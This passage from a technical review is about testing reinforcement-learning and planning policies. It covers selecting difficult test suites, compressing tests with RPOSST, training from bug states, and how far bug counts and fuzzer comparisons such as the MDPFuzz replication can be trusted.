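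The method sorts the cases into a grid by how much the policies' observations vary and how confident the policies are in the starting state. It keeps only the most difficult case in each cell, because choosing the most difficult cases overall could fill the test suite with near-copies.

Betten and colleagues tested the method on simplified versions of four Atari games. A policy failed if its game ended within ten steps. They used 15 policies to select the test cases and 20 others of similar quality to evaluate them. For comparison, they built suites from cases that a single policy had failed and at least one other policy had passed.

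These single-policy suites were often poor tests of other policies. In Breakout, cases from the existing fuzzer MDPFuzz made only 23.5 per cent of the evaluation runs fail. Using 15 policies to select from the same cases raised the failure rate by about 17 percentage points. In the other three games, the gains were between 5 and 10 points. The gains were mostly larger, up to 23 points in Asterix, when the difficulty score also guided the generation of new cases.

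Checking that a case is solvable made a large difference in some games. In Space Invaders, only 38.3 per cent of the cases that MDPFuzz had found were solved by at least one policy. Many of the others are probably impossible to solve.

The computation the method needs grows in proportion to the number of selecting policies, but each additional policy helps less. With *m* policies, the highest possible difficulty is (*m* − 1)/*m*, which is 0.80 for five policies, 0.90 for ten and 0.95 for 20.

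The grid also prevents a few unusual cases from dominating the suite. In Asterix, Betten and colleagues compared the grid-based suite with a suite of the 2,500 most difficult cases. One policy accounted for 91 per cent of all passes in the suite of difficult cases, whereas passes in the grid-based suite were spread almost evenly over the 20 evaluation policies.

A developer who wants to rank policies with such a suite should not use those same policies to select its cases. If 14 selecting policies fail a case and one passes, the case enters the suite because of that one success, which gives the successful policy an unfair advantage if it is also a candidate. The experiments measured how difficult and varied the suites were, but not whether they led to a better choice of policy. Policies may also rank differently on a suite of rare, difficult states than on the states they usually meet in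 practice.

### A small test that predicts the full one

If each test is slow, running every candidate policy on a large suite may take too long. *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (Morrill, Walsh and colleagues, 2023) presents RPOSST, which picks a few test cases whose weighted average comes close to the result of the full test.

Suppose the full test has four cases of equal weight. Policy P passes only cases 1 and 2, and policy Q passes only cases 1 and 3, so both score 1/2. A short test with cases 1 and 4 would also give both policies 1/2. But a short test with cases 1 and 2 would give P a score of 1 and Q a score of 1/2, so P would wrongly seem better.

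RPOSST first runs a set of existing policies, the tuning policies, on every test case. It then looks for a short test with small errors on these policies. Two uncertainties make this harder. Future policies may differ from the existing ones, and developers may later change how much each test case matters. RPOSST handles both by treating the search as a game between two players:

1. The first player proposes a short test, with a weight for each case.
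2. The program draws *N* random pairs, each consisting of a tuning policy and a set of weights for the full test.
3. The second player picks the *k* pairs for which the short test has the largest errors.
4. The first player adjusts the test to reduce these errors, and the game repeats.

If *k* equals *N*, the first player only has to keep the average error low. With *k* = 1 and *N* = 100, the test has to work well even in unfavourable cases.

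In one experiment, Morrill and colleagues used 46 policies for one-on-one races in the video game *Gran Turismo 7*. Each policy was both a candidate and a possible opponent, so fully testing a candidate meant racing it against all 46. RPOSST reduced this to two opponents. The researchers ran 100 trials, hiding a different random fifth of the candidates' results in each, and RPOSST picked the same two opponents in 90 of them. One opponent won about half of its races, and the other was weaker but helped identify the worst and best candidates. Races against these two identified the same three strongest policies as the full test.

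The researchers also tested RPOSST on a toy racing game and on results from computer poker competitions. Its largest errors were usually no larger than those of the best simpler method. The clearest improvement was in the 2017 poker data, where weighting the selected opponents equally worked poorly. When the racing score included a penalty for collisions, all methods had larger errors and RPOSST had little advantage.

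RPOSST saves time only if many policies remain to be tested, because the tuning policies have to go through the full test first. Its guarantee covers future policies only if they resemble mixtures of the tuning policies. Checkpoints from similar training runs are therefore a sensible choice for tuning, but a policy with a new architecture and new weaknesses might do well on the short test and badly on the full one.

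RPOSST also reproduces the flaws of the full test, because it chooses the short test only to predict the full test's score. If the full test counts unavoidable failures, the short test's score will reflect them too. A developer could in principle apply RPOSST to an oracle's verdicts to reduce a large pool of states to the most informative ones. But the short test would then predict how many bugs the oracle finds, so if the oracle tends to miss certain kinds of bugs, the predicted count would omit them too.

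## Using tests during training

A developer who selects a policy after training can only pick from the checkpoints that training produced. During training, the developer can use tests to choose which checkpoint to train further, or to find states where the policy has bugs and start training episodes from them.

### A tree of saved policies

Training normally continues from the newest weights, even if the last epoch made the policy worse. In 2025, Eisenhut and colleagues published a training algorithm for ASNets that saves every policy and can resume training from any of them. It works as follows:

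1. In the start-up phase, draw four random sets of weights and train each for five epochs. Save every policy along the way and test it on the validation tasks.
2. Consider the saved policies that have fewer successors than a fixed limit, and choose the one with the best test score. This is the three-part score also used for the final selection.
3. Train the chosen policy for one epoch. Save the result as its successor and test it.
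4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget of epochs is used up.
5. Select the final policy from all the saved ones, however many successors they have.

All policies share one set of training examples, which grows as the teacher labels more states. Training the same policy twice usually gives two different successors, because each epoch draws its examples at random and the set may have grown in between. The validation tasks never supply training examples, so they influence training only through the choice in step 2.

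The experiments compared four variants:

| Variant | Successors allowed | Which policy to train next |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 1 | The newest, with equal time for each of the four starts |
| Line with testing | 1 | The one with the best test score |
| Tree | 4 | A random one |
| Tree with testing | 4 | The one with the best test score |

The plain line variant is closest to ordinary training. It has no second phase, so with a budget of 40 epochs, each of the four starts gets ten. The other variants use 20 epochs for the start-up phase and the remaining 20 to train policies selected one at a time.

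The limit on successors matters when an epoch of training makes a policy worse. Suppose a policy scores 0.8, its successor scores 0.5, and the newest policies from the other three starts score 0.6. If each policy may have only one successor, the program moves on to one of the other starts and never trains the 0.8 policy again. If the limit is four, the program can train that policy three more times.

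### Results by training budget

Eisenhut and colleagues selected the final policy by test score in all four variants, so the comparison shows only how testing and branching affected the training. They ran each variant four times. The table gives the average number of test tasks solved in each of five domains and the total over all ten.

| Domain | Line, 40 epochs | Line with testing, 40 | Tree, 40 | Tree with testing, 40 | Line, 240 epochs | Line with testing, 240 | Tree, 240 | Tree with testing, 240 |
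|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 44.3 | 47.8 | 35.8 | 43.8 | 50.3 | 52.0 | 53.5 | 53.0 |
| Childsnack | 29.5 | 36.8 | 32.5 | 32.8 | 35.8 | 47.0 | 42.0 | 39.3 |
| Floortile | 16.3 | 20.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 23.0 | 18.8 | 22.0 | 19.8 |
| Spanner | 74.3 | 67.0 | 72.8 | 75.8 | 73.0 | 67.0 | 78.8 | 69.0 |
| Transport | 41.5 | 38.5 | 28.5 | 39.3 | 41.0 | 38.8 | 40.8 | 40.3 |
| All ten (594 tasks) | 410 | 412 | 358 | 387 | 434 | 427 | 443 | 427 |

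With 40 epochs, testing clearly helped the tree variant, which solved more tasks in eight of the ten domains. It made little difference to the line variant overall. Coverage rose from 29.5 to 36.8 tasks in Childsnack but fell by the same amount in Spanner, from 74.3 to 67.0.

With 240 epochs, testing did more harm than good. The tree variant solved fewer tasks with testing in eight domains, with the largest loss in Spanner, where coverage fell from 78.8 to 69.0. The line variant solved 11 more tasks with testing in Childsnack but lost more than that elsewhere. It also did better without testing at intermediate budgets, solving 420 tasks after 60 epochs and 440 after 80, compared with 413 and 417 with testing.

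Many of the differences within single domains may be due to chance. In Childsnack, the plain line variant solved an average of 29.5 tasks with 40 epochs, 18.8 with 60 and 39.8 with 80. Extra training is unlikely to have made the policies that much worse and then that much better, so an average over four runs can apparently be off by ten tasks. The gain from testing in Childsnack was smaller, at 7.3 tasks.

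The random tree gives weak results at 40 epochs because a random choice often falls on an early policy, which keeps the branches short. If every saved policy has about the same chance of being chosen, a policy added near the end of a 40-epoch run has had only about four epochs of training, compared with ten in the line variant. That is too little training for Floortile, where no policy from the start-up phase solved any test task. Using tests to choose the policy makes the branches longer because the best policies are usually recent.

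By the same calculation, a policy added to the random tree at the end of a 240-epoch run has had about six epochs of training, compared with 60 in the line variant. Yet the random tree had the highest total. Eisenhut and colleagues suspect that random branching acts as regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely, but they didn't test this. Another possible reason is that a late epoch draws on a much larger set of examples than an early one.

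### How early selection can lock in a poor branch

In Spanner, the line variant with testing solved 67.0 tasks at every budget from 40 to 240 epochs. The best policies from the start-up phase already solved 66.8, so up to 220 further epochs added only 0.2 tasks. The plain line variant, however, reached 83.5 tasks with 60 epochs.

The likely cause is that the program kept training the policies that had looked best early on. Suppose that after the start-up phase, policy A solves 20 validation tasks and policy B solves 15. A has reached its limit, and its successors all solve between 18 and 20 tasks. B would solve 30 after five more epochs, but the program never trains it because A's newest successor always scores higher.

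Branching can make this worse. Each new successor of A can have up to four successors, so there is always another descendant of A to select for training before B. Random selection avoids this problem because B could still be selected.

Eisenhut and colleagues say testing can hurt when the budget is large because the program ignores some candidates and overfits to the validation tasks. Overfitting is a risk because the same 40 tasks determine which policies to train and which one to keep. If a policy does well on these tasks by luck, the program trains its successors, and the final selection can't reveal the mistake because it uses the same tasks.

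Concentrating training on a few candidates makes more sense when time is short. With 20 epochs left and four starts, an equal split gives each only five more epochs. A longer start-up phase could give candidates that improve slowly at first a fairer chance, but all the experiments used five epochs per start.

Testing during training also takes more time than testing afterwards, since the next epoch can't begin until the test is finished. With a limit of two minutes per validation task, testing can add more than seven hours over 220 epochs, even if all the tasks run in parallel.

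### Starting episodes where the policy does badly

Eisenhut and colleagues suggest using the bugs to guide training, but leave this to future work. Researchers in reinforcement learning had already tried it by changing where training episodes start. If some episodes on the ring start in cell 1, for example, the policy that always steps up can learn to take the better action there, which is to step down.

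This requires a simulator that can start in any chosen state. It also requires a way to choose the states.

Gros, Höller and colleagues (2021), in *DSMC Evaluation Stages*, chose them by regularly interrupting training to evaluate the policy. Gros, Groß and colleagues (2023) extended the work under the same title. Their evaluation uses statistical model checking, which runs the policy from a state until the average result is accurate to within a chosen margin. The researchers divide the initial states into regions and evaluate one state from each. They then start more episodes in regions where the policy does badly:

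$$p_i \propto (1 - E_i + \varepsilon)\,\beta_i$$

Here $E_i$ is the result for region *i* on a scale from 0 to 1, $\beta_i$ is the region's original share of starts, and ε is a small number. Suppose two regions originally have equal shares, the policy reaches the goal with probability 0.9 from one and 0.4 from the other, and ε is 0.1. The weights are 0.2 and 0.7, so 78 per cent of new episodes start in the weaker region. The extended version added ε to keep every region in training, because a network can get worse in regions it is no longer trained on, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

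Many algorithms store past steps in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly. A second version of the method leaves the start states unchanged and replays steps more often if their episode began in a weak region.

The researchers tested both on Racetrack, a grid task in which a car has to reach a goal line without hitting a wall, and attempts to change its speed sometimes fail. According to *DSMC Evaluation Stages*, the variance in reward between starting cells fell by up to about 40 per cent compared with standard training, and the average reward rose slightly. However, the researchers trained several policies with each method and reported the best result, so a developer who trains only once may see less benefit.

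### From low values to estimated gaps

A state can have a low value without being a bug. If the ground is so slippery that no car can get out of an alley more than half the time, training from the alley can't raise the success rate above 0.5. But the formula above would keep starting episodes there.

Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages*, replaced the value with an estimate of regret, the difference between what the best policy and the current one achieve from a state. This is the same quantity as the gap in the definition of a bug. Since the optimal value is unknown, their method, RARE, uses the best result from earlier evaluations of nearby states:

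$$\hat R(s) = E_{\text{best}}(s) - E_\pi(s)$$

If the policy now escapes from the alley with probability 0.5 and has never done better, the estimated regret is 0. If it succeeds from another cell with probability 0.7 but once reached 0.9, the estimate is 0.2, so training should concentrate on that cell. For a state with no evaluated neighbours, the method assumes that a perfect result is possible.

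The estimated regret can be too high when a nearby state is easier, for example because it is on the other side of a wall. It can also be too low. If no policy found the good route during training, the estimate is zero even though the state is a bug.

RARE also removes the need for a broad set of initial states. It saves some of the states the policy visits, prioritizing those that are unfamiliar or whose value the network predicts poorly, and starts later episodes from them. RARE gives these saved states more weight the better the policy does from the ordinary initial states.

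On one Racetrack map, policies trained with standard deep Q-learning reached the goal with probability 0.50. Go-Explore, which returns to rarely visited states, raised this to 0.65, and RARE to 0.74. When Gros and colleagues removed the regret estimate from RARE and trained on a map with a difficult alley, training used states from the alley too often, although the policy could hardly improve there, and the results were worse. The reported averages leave out training runs in which the policy never reached the goal.

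### Repairing a policy with safe examples

Training from a bug state works only if the policy eventually finds a better action by itself. Search-based repair instead supplies a better action for the policy to learn.

The tests come from *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022). A search program looks for one successful run through the task and backs up whenever it reaches an unsafe state. If its first attempts from a state fail and a later one succeeds, it records that state as a boundary state. The tester runs the policy from each boundary state and checks whether it stays safe for a fixed number of steps. Failures there are usually avoidable, because the search has already found a safe continuation.

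In *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data* (2024), Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues used the failed tests to repair policies. They varied the successful run to produce many others and selected the steps close to the failures. They then retrained the policy on a mixture of these steps and its own experience. They gradually raised the share of successful examples from zero to a half so that the policy wouldn't change too abruptly.

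They tried this on policies for the video game *Super Mario Bros.* and compared it with training for longer. In level 4, longer training made the policies less safe. The first round of repair also made them less safe because, although it fixed most of the original failures, it caused new ones elsewhere. After a second round, only one test case still failed, in three of the five repetitions.

In level 3, the policies passed almost all the tests after the first round but earned little reward, because they failed at a point in the level that no test covered. The researchers added successful examples from that point, and the second round raised the reward while keeping the number of failed tests low.

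They also repaired a policy that had to cross three rooms without stepping in lava. According to the text, the share of failed tests fell from 16 per cent to 0.62 per cent, but the chart's scale ends at about 3 per cent, so the first figure may be a misprint for 1.6. Longer training brought no improvement.

### The 2022 feasibility study

The direct forerunner of the 2025 algorithm was a small study in *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2022). The paper presents Nomos, a language for writing requirements on *k* runs of a model, such as π-fuzz's comparison of a state with an easier one. For Lunar Lander, *k* is 20 because each test compares ten landings from one state with ten from the other.

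Christakis and colleagues then used the violations to guide training. They tested the policy at regular intervals and started some later episodes from the bugs they found. They raised the probability of such starts during training so that the policy could learn the basic task first. They prioritized recent bugs but also kept older ones to stop the policy from forgetting them.

Ten policies were trained normally and ten with guidance. From each training run, the version with the fewest bugs and the version with the highest reward were selected. The table shows averages over the ten runs for each training method.

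| Version picked | Bugs, normal | Bugs, guided | Reward, normal | Reward, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest bugs | 16.7 | 10.9 | 176.6 | 192.7 |
| Highest reward | 22.7 | 18.4 | 206.7 | 229.1 |

In eight of the ten pairs of runs, guided training produced a version with fewer bugs than any from normal training, and in the other two it tied. It also reached a higher maximum reward in nine pairs. The results are encouraging but come from a single game.

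### The 2025 algorithm

Eniser and colleagues developed the idea into an algorithm in 2025 and tested it in six environments. It works as follows:

1. Before training begins, generate a fixed pool of pairs, each with a state and an easier variant of it.
2. After every 2 per cent of the training, test the current policy on all pairs, using the oracle described earlier that compares repeated runs from both states.
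3. Add the flagged states to a collection of bugs.
4. Start each new episode from a random bug in the collection with probability *p\**, and from an ordinary initial state otherwise.
5. Update the policy with the usual training method, recalculate *p\**, and continue.

Repeated tests are necessary because a state that the policy once handled well can become a bug during training. The collection can also hold several copies of a state, which makes training start more often from persistent bugs. A state that the oracle flags in four tests is a starting point four times as often as one it flags in a single test. But the algorithm never removes a copy, so a bug that took a long time to fix remains a frequent starting point after it is fixed. That uses up episodes, though it may also help the policy retain the solution.

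The probability *p\** depends on how steady the policy's recent rewards are. The program divides each reward by the highest one and calculates Δ, the average change from one episode to the next. Then

$$p^* = \alpha(1 - \Delta),$$

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. Suppose the last three episodes earned 80, 100 and 90. Dividing by 100 gives 0.8, 1.0 and 0.9. The changes are 0.2 and 0.1, so Δ is 0.15. With α = 0.5,

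$$p^* = 0.5 \times (1 - 0.15) = 0.425,$$

and about 42 per cent of new episodes start from a bug. If the rewards vary more, *p\** falls and the policy spends more time on ordinary initial states.

The formula measures how steady a policy's rewards are, not how high they are. A policy that earns 10 in every episode has a Δ of zero and gets the maximum probability of 0.5, even if a good policy would earn 100. In the 2022 study, by contrast, early training concentrated on ordinary starts regardless of the rewards.

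The published formula can also fail when rewards are negative. If a spacecraft receives −100 in one episode and 10 in the next, dividing by the highest reward gives −10 and 1. Δ is then 11 and *p\** is −5, which isn't a probability. The formula therefore needs an additional rule for games such as Lunar Lander, where a crash subtracts 100 points.

### Results in six environments

In each environment, Eniser and colleagues trained policies five times with the standard method and five times with guidance. They set α to 0.35 in Go To Object and 0.5 in the other environments. They grouped the tested policies by reward and compared the number of bugs within each group, leaving out policies that performed poorly.

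| Environment | Pairs in the pool | Effect of guided training on bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 1,000 | Fewer at all reward levels |
| Highway | 1,000 | Substantially fewer at all reward levels |
| Go To Object | 500 | Fewer in the two highest groups, mixed below |
| Dynamic Obstacle | 500 | Slightly fewer on average at all reward levels |
| Intersection | 500 | Fewer in some groups, more in another |
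| Bipedal Walker | 1,000 | Fewer for rewards from 230 to 250, otherwise similar |

They describe the results as clearly positive in Lunar Lander and Highway, mildly positive in Go To Object and Dynamic Obstacle, and mixed in the other two.

Grouping by reward compares policies that are about equally good at the ordinary task. Without this grouping, a difference in bugs could reflect a difference in overall skill. However, the number of policies in each group overstates the evidence, because policies from the same run resemble each other. Testing after every 2 per cent of training gives about 50 policies per run, or 250 from five runs, but only five independent runs per method.

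The grouping also does not show how often each method reaches a high reward, so the researchers reported this separately. Guided training produced somewhat fewer high-reward policies, but always some in the top group. In the 2022 study, by contrast, guidance usually raised the highest reward. Developers who keep all checkpoints can still choose a good one, but those who keep only the last have a slightly higher risk of ending up with a weaker policy.

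### Forgetting and overfitting

Eniser and colleagues offer two explanations for the weaker results. In difficult environments such as Bipedal Walker, training is unstable, and a policy that practises on bugs quickly forgets how to solve the task from ordinary initial states. It then forgets the bugs as it relearns the ordinary task, and the cycle repeats without improvement. They also note that Bipedal Walker is the only one of the six environments with continuous actions.

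Overfitting is a danger when the policy has few bugs, as in Go To Object. Training then starts repeatedly from the same few states, and the policy may learn them individually without improving elsewhere. The researchers therefore used a lower α there, since higher values could reduce the reward from ordinary initial states. These explanations are plausible, but the experiments didn't test them separately.

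Overfitting may also explain part of the reduction in bugs in the other environments, because the bugs are counted on the same fixed pool that supplies the training states. A policy with guided training has already trained on states where the researchers later look for bugs, while a policy with standard training has not. The *Super Mario* policies that passed the tests in level 3 but failed at an untested point show that such overfitting can happen. A developer could measure how much of the improvement carries over to new states by generating a second pool and using it only to count bugs.

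## How far a bug count can be trusted

Choosing or training policies by bug count makes sense only if the policy with fewer flagged states is better. Even with a sound oracle, the worse policy can have the lower count because of missed bugs, an unrepresentative pool of test states, or chance.

### Unequal recall

A sound oracle flags only bugs, so the number of flagged states is a lower bound on the number of bugs in the pool. But the policy with more flagged states doesn't necessarily have more bugs. Suppose that in a pool of 100 states, policy A has 40 bugs and policy B has 30. If the oracle finds 50 per cent of A's bugs and 90 per cent of B's, it flags 20 states for A and 27 for B, so A looks better although it has more bugs.

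The order of the counts reverses when recall differs between the policies by a larger factor than the number of bugs does, here 1.8 against 1.33. Low recall alone doesn't reverse it. If the oracle found half of the bugs in each policy, the counts would be 20 and 15, in the right order.

Recall can differ between policies because they make different kinds of mistakes. In Childsnack, for example, oracles flag many needlessly long plans but very few failures, so a tester should report solved and unsolved states separately. A policy also gets few flags if the checkpoints it is compared with share its mistakes. Using the same checkpoints for all candidates reduces this problem. Sievers and colleagues tested one selected policy per domain, so their results don't show how much recall varies between policies.

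The tester can also look for an upper bound on the number of bugs by proving that some states are not bugs. Suppose the tester proves this for 50 of the 100 states under A and 65 under B. A then has between 20 and 50 bugs, and B has between 27 and 35. Because these ranges overlap, the tester can't yet tell which policy has fewer bugs.

### States that rarely occur in use

A bug count gives every state in the pool the same weight, however often the state occurs in practice. The table compares the policy that always steps up on the ring with one that steps down from cells 1 to 4 and up from cell 5. It shows how far each policy's cost exceeds the lowest possible cost, and an invented distribution of starting cells.

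| Start cell | Share of starts in use, % | Extra cost, always up | Extra cost, mostly down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 70 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

If all cells count equally, the second policy is better. It has one bug instead of two, and its average extra cost is 0.4 instead of 1.2. In use, however, the second policy starts from a bug 70 per cent of the time and the first 10 per cent of the time, so their average extra costs are 1.4 and 0.3.

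Random walks produce another weighting, because a state is more likely to enter the pool if many short walks lead to it. A tester who knows how often each state occurs in use can weight the results accordingly. This information is rarely available before deployment, but the tester can still check whether the ranking stays the same under several plausible weightings. An unweighted count is still useful for debugging, since a developer may want to repair a rare bug if it leads to a collision.

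### One mistake, many bugs

Every state on a run up to the last mistake counts as a bug, so a policy that makes one late mistake can have more bugs than a policy that makes several early ones.

Researchers have tried to correct for this by counting connected regions of bugs, cells of a grid laid over the starting conditions, or, in safety testing, faults. None of these counts fully solves the problem. Counting regions counts cells 1 and 2 of the ring only once, although the policy that always steps up decides wrongly in both. A count of grid cells depends on the size of the cells.

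Another option is to group failures by what the policy did. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) describes each run by two measurements and sorts the runs into a 50 by 50 grid. In Lunar Lander, the measurements are the spacecraft's horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touches the ground. In Taxi, where a car must pick up and deliver a passenger, they are the numbers of actions before and after the pick-up.

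The researchers compared two search methods based on such grids with random testing and with MDPFuzz, a fuzzer that favours unfamiliar runs. MAP-Elites keeps the lowest-reward run in each cell and creates new tests by changing the starting conditions of these runs. Novelty Search ignores the reward and looks only for unfamiliar behaviour. The researchers gave each method 5,000 tests and repeated the experiment ten times. The table shows, as a percentage, how many more or fewer failing starting conditions each method found than random testing.

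| Environment | MAP-Elites | Novelty Search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bipedal Walker | +30 | +56 | +17 |
| Lunar Lander | up to +206 | up to +152 | about the same |
| Taxi | up to +12 | −23 | −27 |

Finding more failures did not always mean finding more kinds of failure. In Lunar Lander, the failures found by MAP-Elites covered 189 per cent more grid cells than those found by random testing, and the failures found by Novelty Search covered 138 per cent more. There was no clear difference in any other environment. In Bipedal Walker, Novelty Search found 56 per cent more failures than random testing, but they covered about the same number of cells.

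The result also depends on how testers define a kind of failure. In Lunar Lander, the final states of failed runs were up to 30 per cent closer together with the two grid-based methods than with random testing. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the spacecraft first touched the ground in many different places but later hit the same edge of the landscape. In Taxi, MDPFuzz found the fewest failures, but the final states of those failures were up to 50 per cent further apart than with random testing.

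The choice of measurements also affected the search. Across four pairs of measurements in Bipedal Walker, Novelty Search found from about 20 per cent fewer failures than random testing to 90 per cent more. Grid counts from only one of the three environments clearly support the study's conclusion that grid-based search finds more diverse failures. All runs used fixed random events, so the counts leave out failures that occur only under other events.

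### Sampling error

Finding no bugs in a small pool is weak evidence that a policy has none. By the same rule as for the humanoid that rarely fell, *n* independent tests without a bug show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the bug rate is below about 3/*n*. The exact limit is the rate *p* at which the probability of finding no bugs, $(1-p)^n$, is 5 per cent:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

After 100 tests, the limit is about 3 per cent, assuming the oracle finds every bug. If it finds only half of them, the limit doubles to about 6 per cent.

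States from the same random walk are not independent, because neighbouring states often share a bug. Suppose a pool of 100 states consists of ten groups of ten, and in each group either all the states are bugs or none are. The tester then has only ten independent observations, and finding no bugs rules out only bug rates above 26 per cent.

Real pools lie between these extremes. In classical planning, all the states in a pool descend from the initial state of one task, so it's safer to treat each task as one observation. A tester can then estimate the error in the bug rate by repeatedly resampling the tasks with replacement and measuring how much the rate varies between samples.

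A biased search looks for bugs on purpose, so it doesn't estimate the failure rate. Kang and colleagues therefore estimated failure rates separately, from 1,000 random starting conditions for each policy. The rates were 1.1 per cent in Mountain Car, 1.6 per cent in Bipedal Walker and 7.2 per cent in the driving simulator CARLA. Even with 1,000 independent tests, a measured rate of 1.1 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.55 to about 2 per cent.

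### The lowest of many counts

Choosing the policy with the lowest bug count makes luck more important. Suppose 240 policies all have a bug rate of 10 per cent, and a perfect oracle tests each on its own 100 independent states. The average count is 10, but some policies will happen to be tested on states with fewer bugs. Any one policy has only a 0.8 per cent chance of showing three bugs or fewer, but the chance that at least one of the 240 does so is 85 per cent.

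The lowest count is 2.7 on average, and there is a 77 per cent chance that it is 2 or 3. A developer who reports it as the selected policy's bug rate would claim about 3 per cent when the true rate is 10 per cent.

To correct this error, the developer can select a policy with the first pool, test it on a fresh pool and report only the second result. The expected count is then 10 again, with a standard error of 3 for a pool of 100 independent states. If the developer tests several finalists on the second pool and picks the best, its result is again too optimistic, and that policy has to be tested on a third pool.

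When all policies are tested on a common pool, a lucky draw of easy states lowers every policy's count. If all policies have the same bugs, they all get the same count, and selecting the lowest adds no optimism. Suppose instead that five of the 100 states are bugs in every policy, and that each policy also has an average of five bugs spread independently over the other 95 states. The lowest of 240 counts is then exactly 5 with a probability of 76 per cent. That is still too low, but it is closer to the average of 10 than the lowest count from separate pools.

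Testing two policies on a common pool of states also makes them easier to compare, since only the states on which they differ matter. Suppose the oracle flags 12 states for A and 8 for B, with seven flagged for both. That leaves five flagged only for A and one only for B. If the policies were equally good and the six states independent, a split at least this uneven would occur 22 per cent of the time. The difference between 12 and 8 is therefore weak evidence that B is better.

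The 240 candidates of Eisenhut and colleagues came from only four sets of starting weights, and neighbouring checkpoints probably share many bugs, which reduces the optimism further. The researchers also measured the selected policies' bug rates on new tasks, which removes it. However, they chose the hindsight policies for doing best on the same test tasks used to measure their coverage, so some of those policies' lead over the other selected policies is probably luck and would shrink on new tasks.

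### MDPFuzz and its replication

A fuzzer may find many bugs for reasons other than its main idea. Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021) reported in *MDPFuzz* that steering their fuzzer towards unfamiliar runs exposed more crashes, but a later replication did not confirm this.

MDPFuzz works as follows:

1. Draw random starting states. Run the policy from each one and from a slightly changed copy, and record how much the reward changes.
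2. Select a state, preferring those with large changes in reward. Change it slightly and run the policy from the result.
3. If the run ends in a crash, report the new starting state.
4. Otherwise, keep the new state for further changes if its run earned less reward than the original's or was unfamiliar.

The last condition is the coverage guidance. To judge how familiar a run of *M* states is, MDPFuzz calculates

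$$p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{M-2}\frac{p(s_t,s_{t+1})}{p(s_t)}.$$

$p(s_t)$ estimates how densely earlier runs covered the area around a state, and $p(s_t,s_{t+1})$ does the same for pairs of consecutive states. Each fraction therefore estimates how usual a step is, and a low product means the run is unfamiliar. MDPFuzz fits the two densities with Gaussian mixtures, which are sums of bell curves, and updates them after each unfamiliar run.

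Pang and colleagues tested five policies for driving, aircraft collision avoidance and two games. In 12 hours of fuzzing, they found between 81 and 162 crashes per policy, averaged over three repetitions. The fuzzer found fewer without coverage guidance. In the aircraft task, the guided fuzzer found 37 new crashes after the first four hours, while the unguided one found hardly any.

These counts are a poor guide to how often the policies crash in use. For one of the driving policies, random sampling found one crash in two hours, while fuzzing found an average of 162 in 12 hours. That is about 27 times as many per hour, although part of the sampling time went into measuring changes in reward.

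For *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) reran the original code and found serious errors. In Cooperative Navigation, a game in which several agents have to reach landmarks without colliding, the program stored references to starting states instead of copies. The states changed during the runs, so the pool filled with final states. After they repaired the code, the unguided version found more failures than the guided one in three of the four use cases. In Cooperative Navigation, they reproduced the guided version's original advantage only when they left at least some of the errors in, so these errors had probably affected the published results.

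The comparison with the unguided fuzzer was also weak. The published code included an unguided version for only one use case, and that version still calculated coverage even though it didn't use the result. If the original experiments did the same, the unguided fuzzer spent much of its running time on an unnecessary calculation.

The researchers then reimplemented MDPFuzz from its published description and tested it on seven use cases. They gave each method 5,000 tests and repeated the experiment five times, or three times for CARLA. The unguided fuzzer found at least as many failures as MDPFuzz in every case. It found 175 per cent more in the aircraft task and 33 per cent more in CARLA. The differences elsewhere were small. Both fuzzers beat random testing in six of the seven cases. In Lunar Lander, where the policy failed from only about 0.5 per cent of starting states, all three methods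 did equally well.

Calculating the coverage also more than doubled the total running time in every use case except CARLA, where the simulation is slow. The unguided fuzzer was at least as good with the same number of tests, and it took less time. Changing the settings of the coverage guidance made little difference.

One reason may be that the product hardly distinguishes between degrees of novelty. Mazouni and colleagues observed that most values were either close to zero or extremely large. Multiplying many fractions can easily produce such extremes. The product of 100 fractions is about 10³⁰ if each is 2, and about 10⁻³⁰ if each is 1/2.

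With so few repetitions, small differences between the fuzzers could be due to chance. The CARLA results also conflict, since the guidance helped with the original code but not with the new version, which follows the published algorithm more closely. The evidence is still strong enough to reject the claim that this form of guidance generally finds more failures. The researchers leave open whether other forms of coverage guidance could help.

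In 2026, Kang and colleagues found that MDPFuzz exposed more crashes than random testing and four other fuzzers, which they attribute to the large number of tests it can run. They used an updated version of MDPFuzz but didn't test one without coverage guidance, so their result doesn't contradict the replication. SeqDivFuzz, a fuzzer that stops runs early if they resemble previous ones, found more varied crashes.

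Other measures of novelty are much faster to compute. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) reports that MDPFuzz takes 0.97 seconds per test to select and evaluate states in Bipedal Walker, while CureFuzz, which measures novelty by curiosity instead, takes 0.011 seconds.

### What time limits and exclusions leave out

Bug counts from tests with a time limit can favour slow policies, because fewer of their states get tested. Suppose an oracle tests 100 states for a fast policy and flags 20, but tests only 40 for a slow policy and flags 12. The slow policy has the lower count but the higher flagged share, at 30 per cent against 20. Testing its other 60 states could leave it with either more or fewer flagged states than the fast policy.

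Published comparisons usually avoid this by counting only the states that all oracles or policies completed, but then the figures no longer describe the whole pool. The comparison by Sievers and colleagues covers 41,175 of a possible 59,400 states (100 for each of 594 tasks), and only about half of the possible states in Floortile. Some pools may have had fewer than 100 states, but the other missing states are probably those with long runs or slow searches, so the results may not hold for the hardest states.

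The bug counts don't cover every task. Eisenhut et al. and Sievers et al. both took their tasks from a planning competition with 90 test tasks per domain, or 900 across ten domains. They excluded the tasks for which the preparations ran out of memory, so 594 remained, including only 39 of the 90 in Rovers.

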